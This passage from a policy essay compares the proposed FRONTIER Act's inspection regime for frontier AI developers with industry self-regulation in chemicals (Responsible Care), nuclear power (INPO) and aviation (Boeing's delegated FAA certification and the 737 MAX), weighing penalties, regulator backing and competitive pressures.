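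Compulsory insurance would therefore be a sensible addition for data theft, failed products and moderately large accidents. Insurers would still need inspectors to tell them what goes on inside a developer, and someone else would have to handle the risk of disasters too large to insure.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

Other dangerous industries have relied on private inspection for decades, and the results have varied widely. The chemical industry started Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and contact with local communities. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

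King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the pollution data that plants had to report to the federal government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than the others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it. The trade association that ran the programme later required outside certification.

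The federal Environmental Protection Agency could enforce the law, but it had no authority over the codes, which were not law. In this respect Responsible Care was more like the White House commitments of 2023 than the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could be fined daily for shutting out its inspector. The comparison is also imperfect because the association had well over a hundred members. The few frontier developers can watch one another more easily, although they also compete more fiercely.

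### Nuclear power: a private inspector with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators had a better experience. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of other operators, so a chief executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. The grades also affect what the industry's mutual insurer charges. INPO spent about $100 million a year around 2010, ten times what Congress now gives CAISI.

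The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because every operator believed that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the plant's managers did little in response. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that staff had been asleep in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board for new leadership, and the top executives left the following year.

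INPO could find the problem, but the company gave way only after the NRC used its power. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement since 1979 is due to INPO.

A Lawfare article recommends a self-regulatory body for AI under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. With only one such body, developers could not choose a more lenient inspector. The article notes that every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

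AI developers may well be hostages of each other too, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete with each other, whereas electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies. Those companies could shut a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival, and they could share safety lessons freely. A frontier AI developer that pauses for half a year may lose its lead, and what it learned about a dangerous model may be a trade secret. Nuclear inspectors also examined a fairly stable technology, whereas AI inspectors would have to revise their methods for almost every new model.

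### Aviation: when the regulator relies on the company

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by noting that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. That is true in law, but Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' staff certify parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. Boeing pays the salaries of its employees who do this work for the FAA.

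This worked well for decades and failed badly with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the plane cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA had felt undue pressure. Congress has since given the FAA a say in which employees may act for it and barred companies from interfering with their work.

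IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's engineers, since they would not be the developer's employees. In most other ways, AI inspectors would start from a worse position. Aviation has detailed standards, decades of accident investigations and tests that predict fairly well how a plane will behave. A regulator can also ground every plane of a given type, but it cannot shut down every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

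The FAA had the authority to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same mistake. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce could then decide to do nothing. Congress could also set a deadline for the Secretary's decision and require written reasons for letting the model run.
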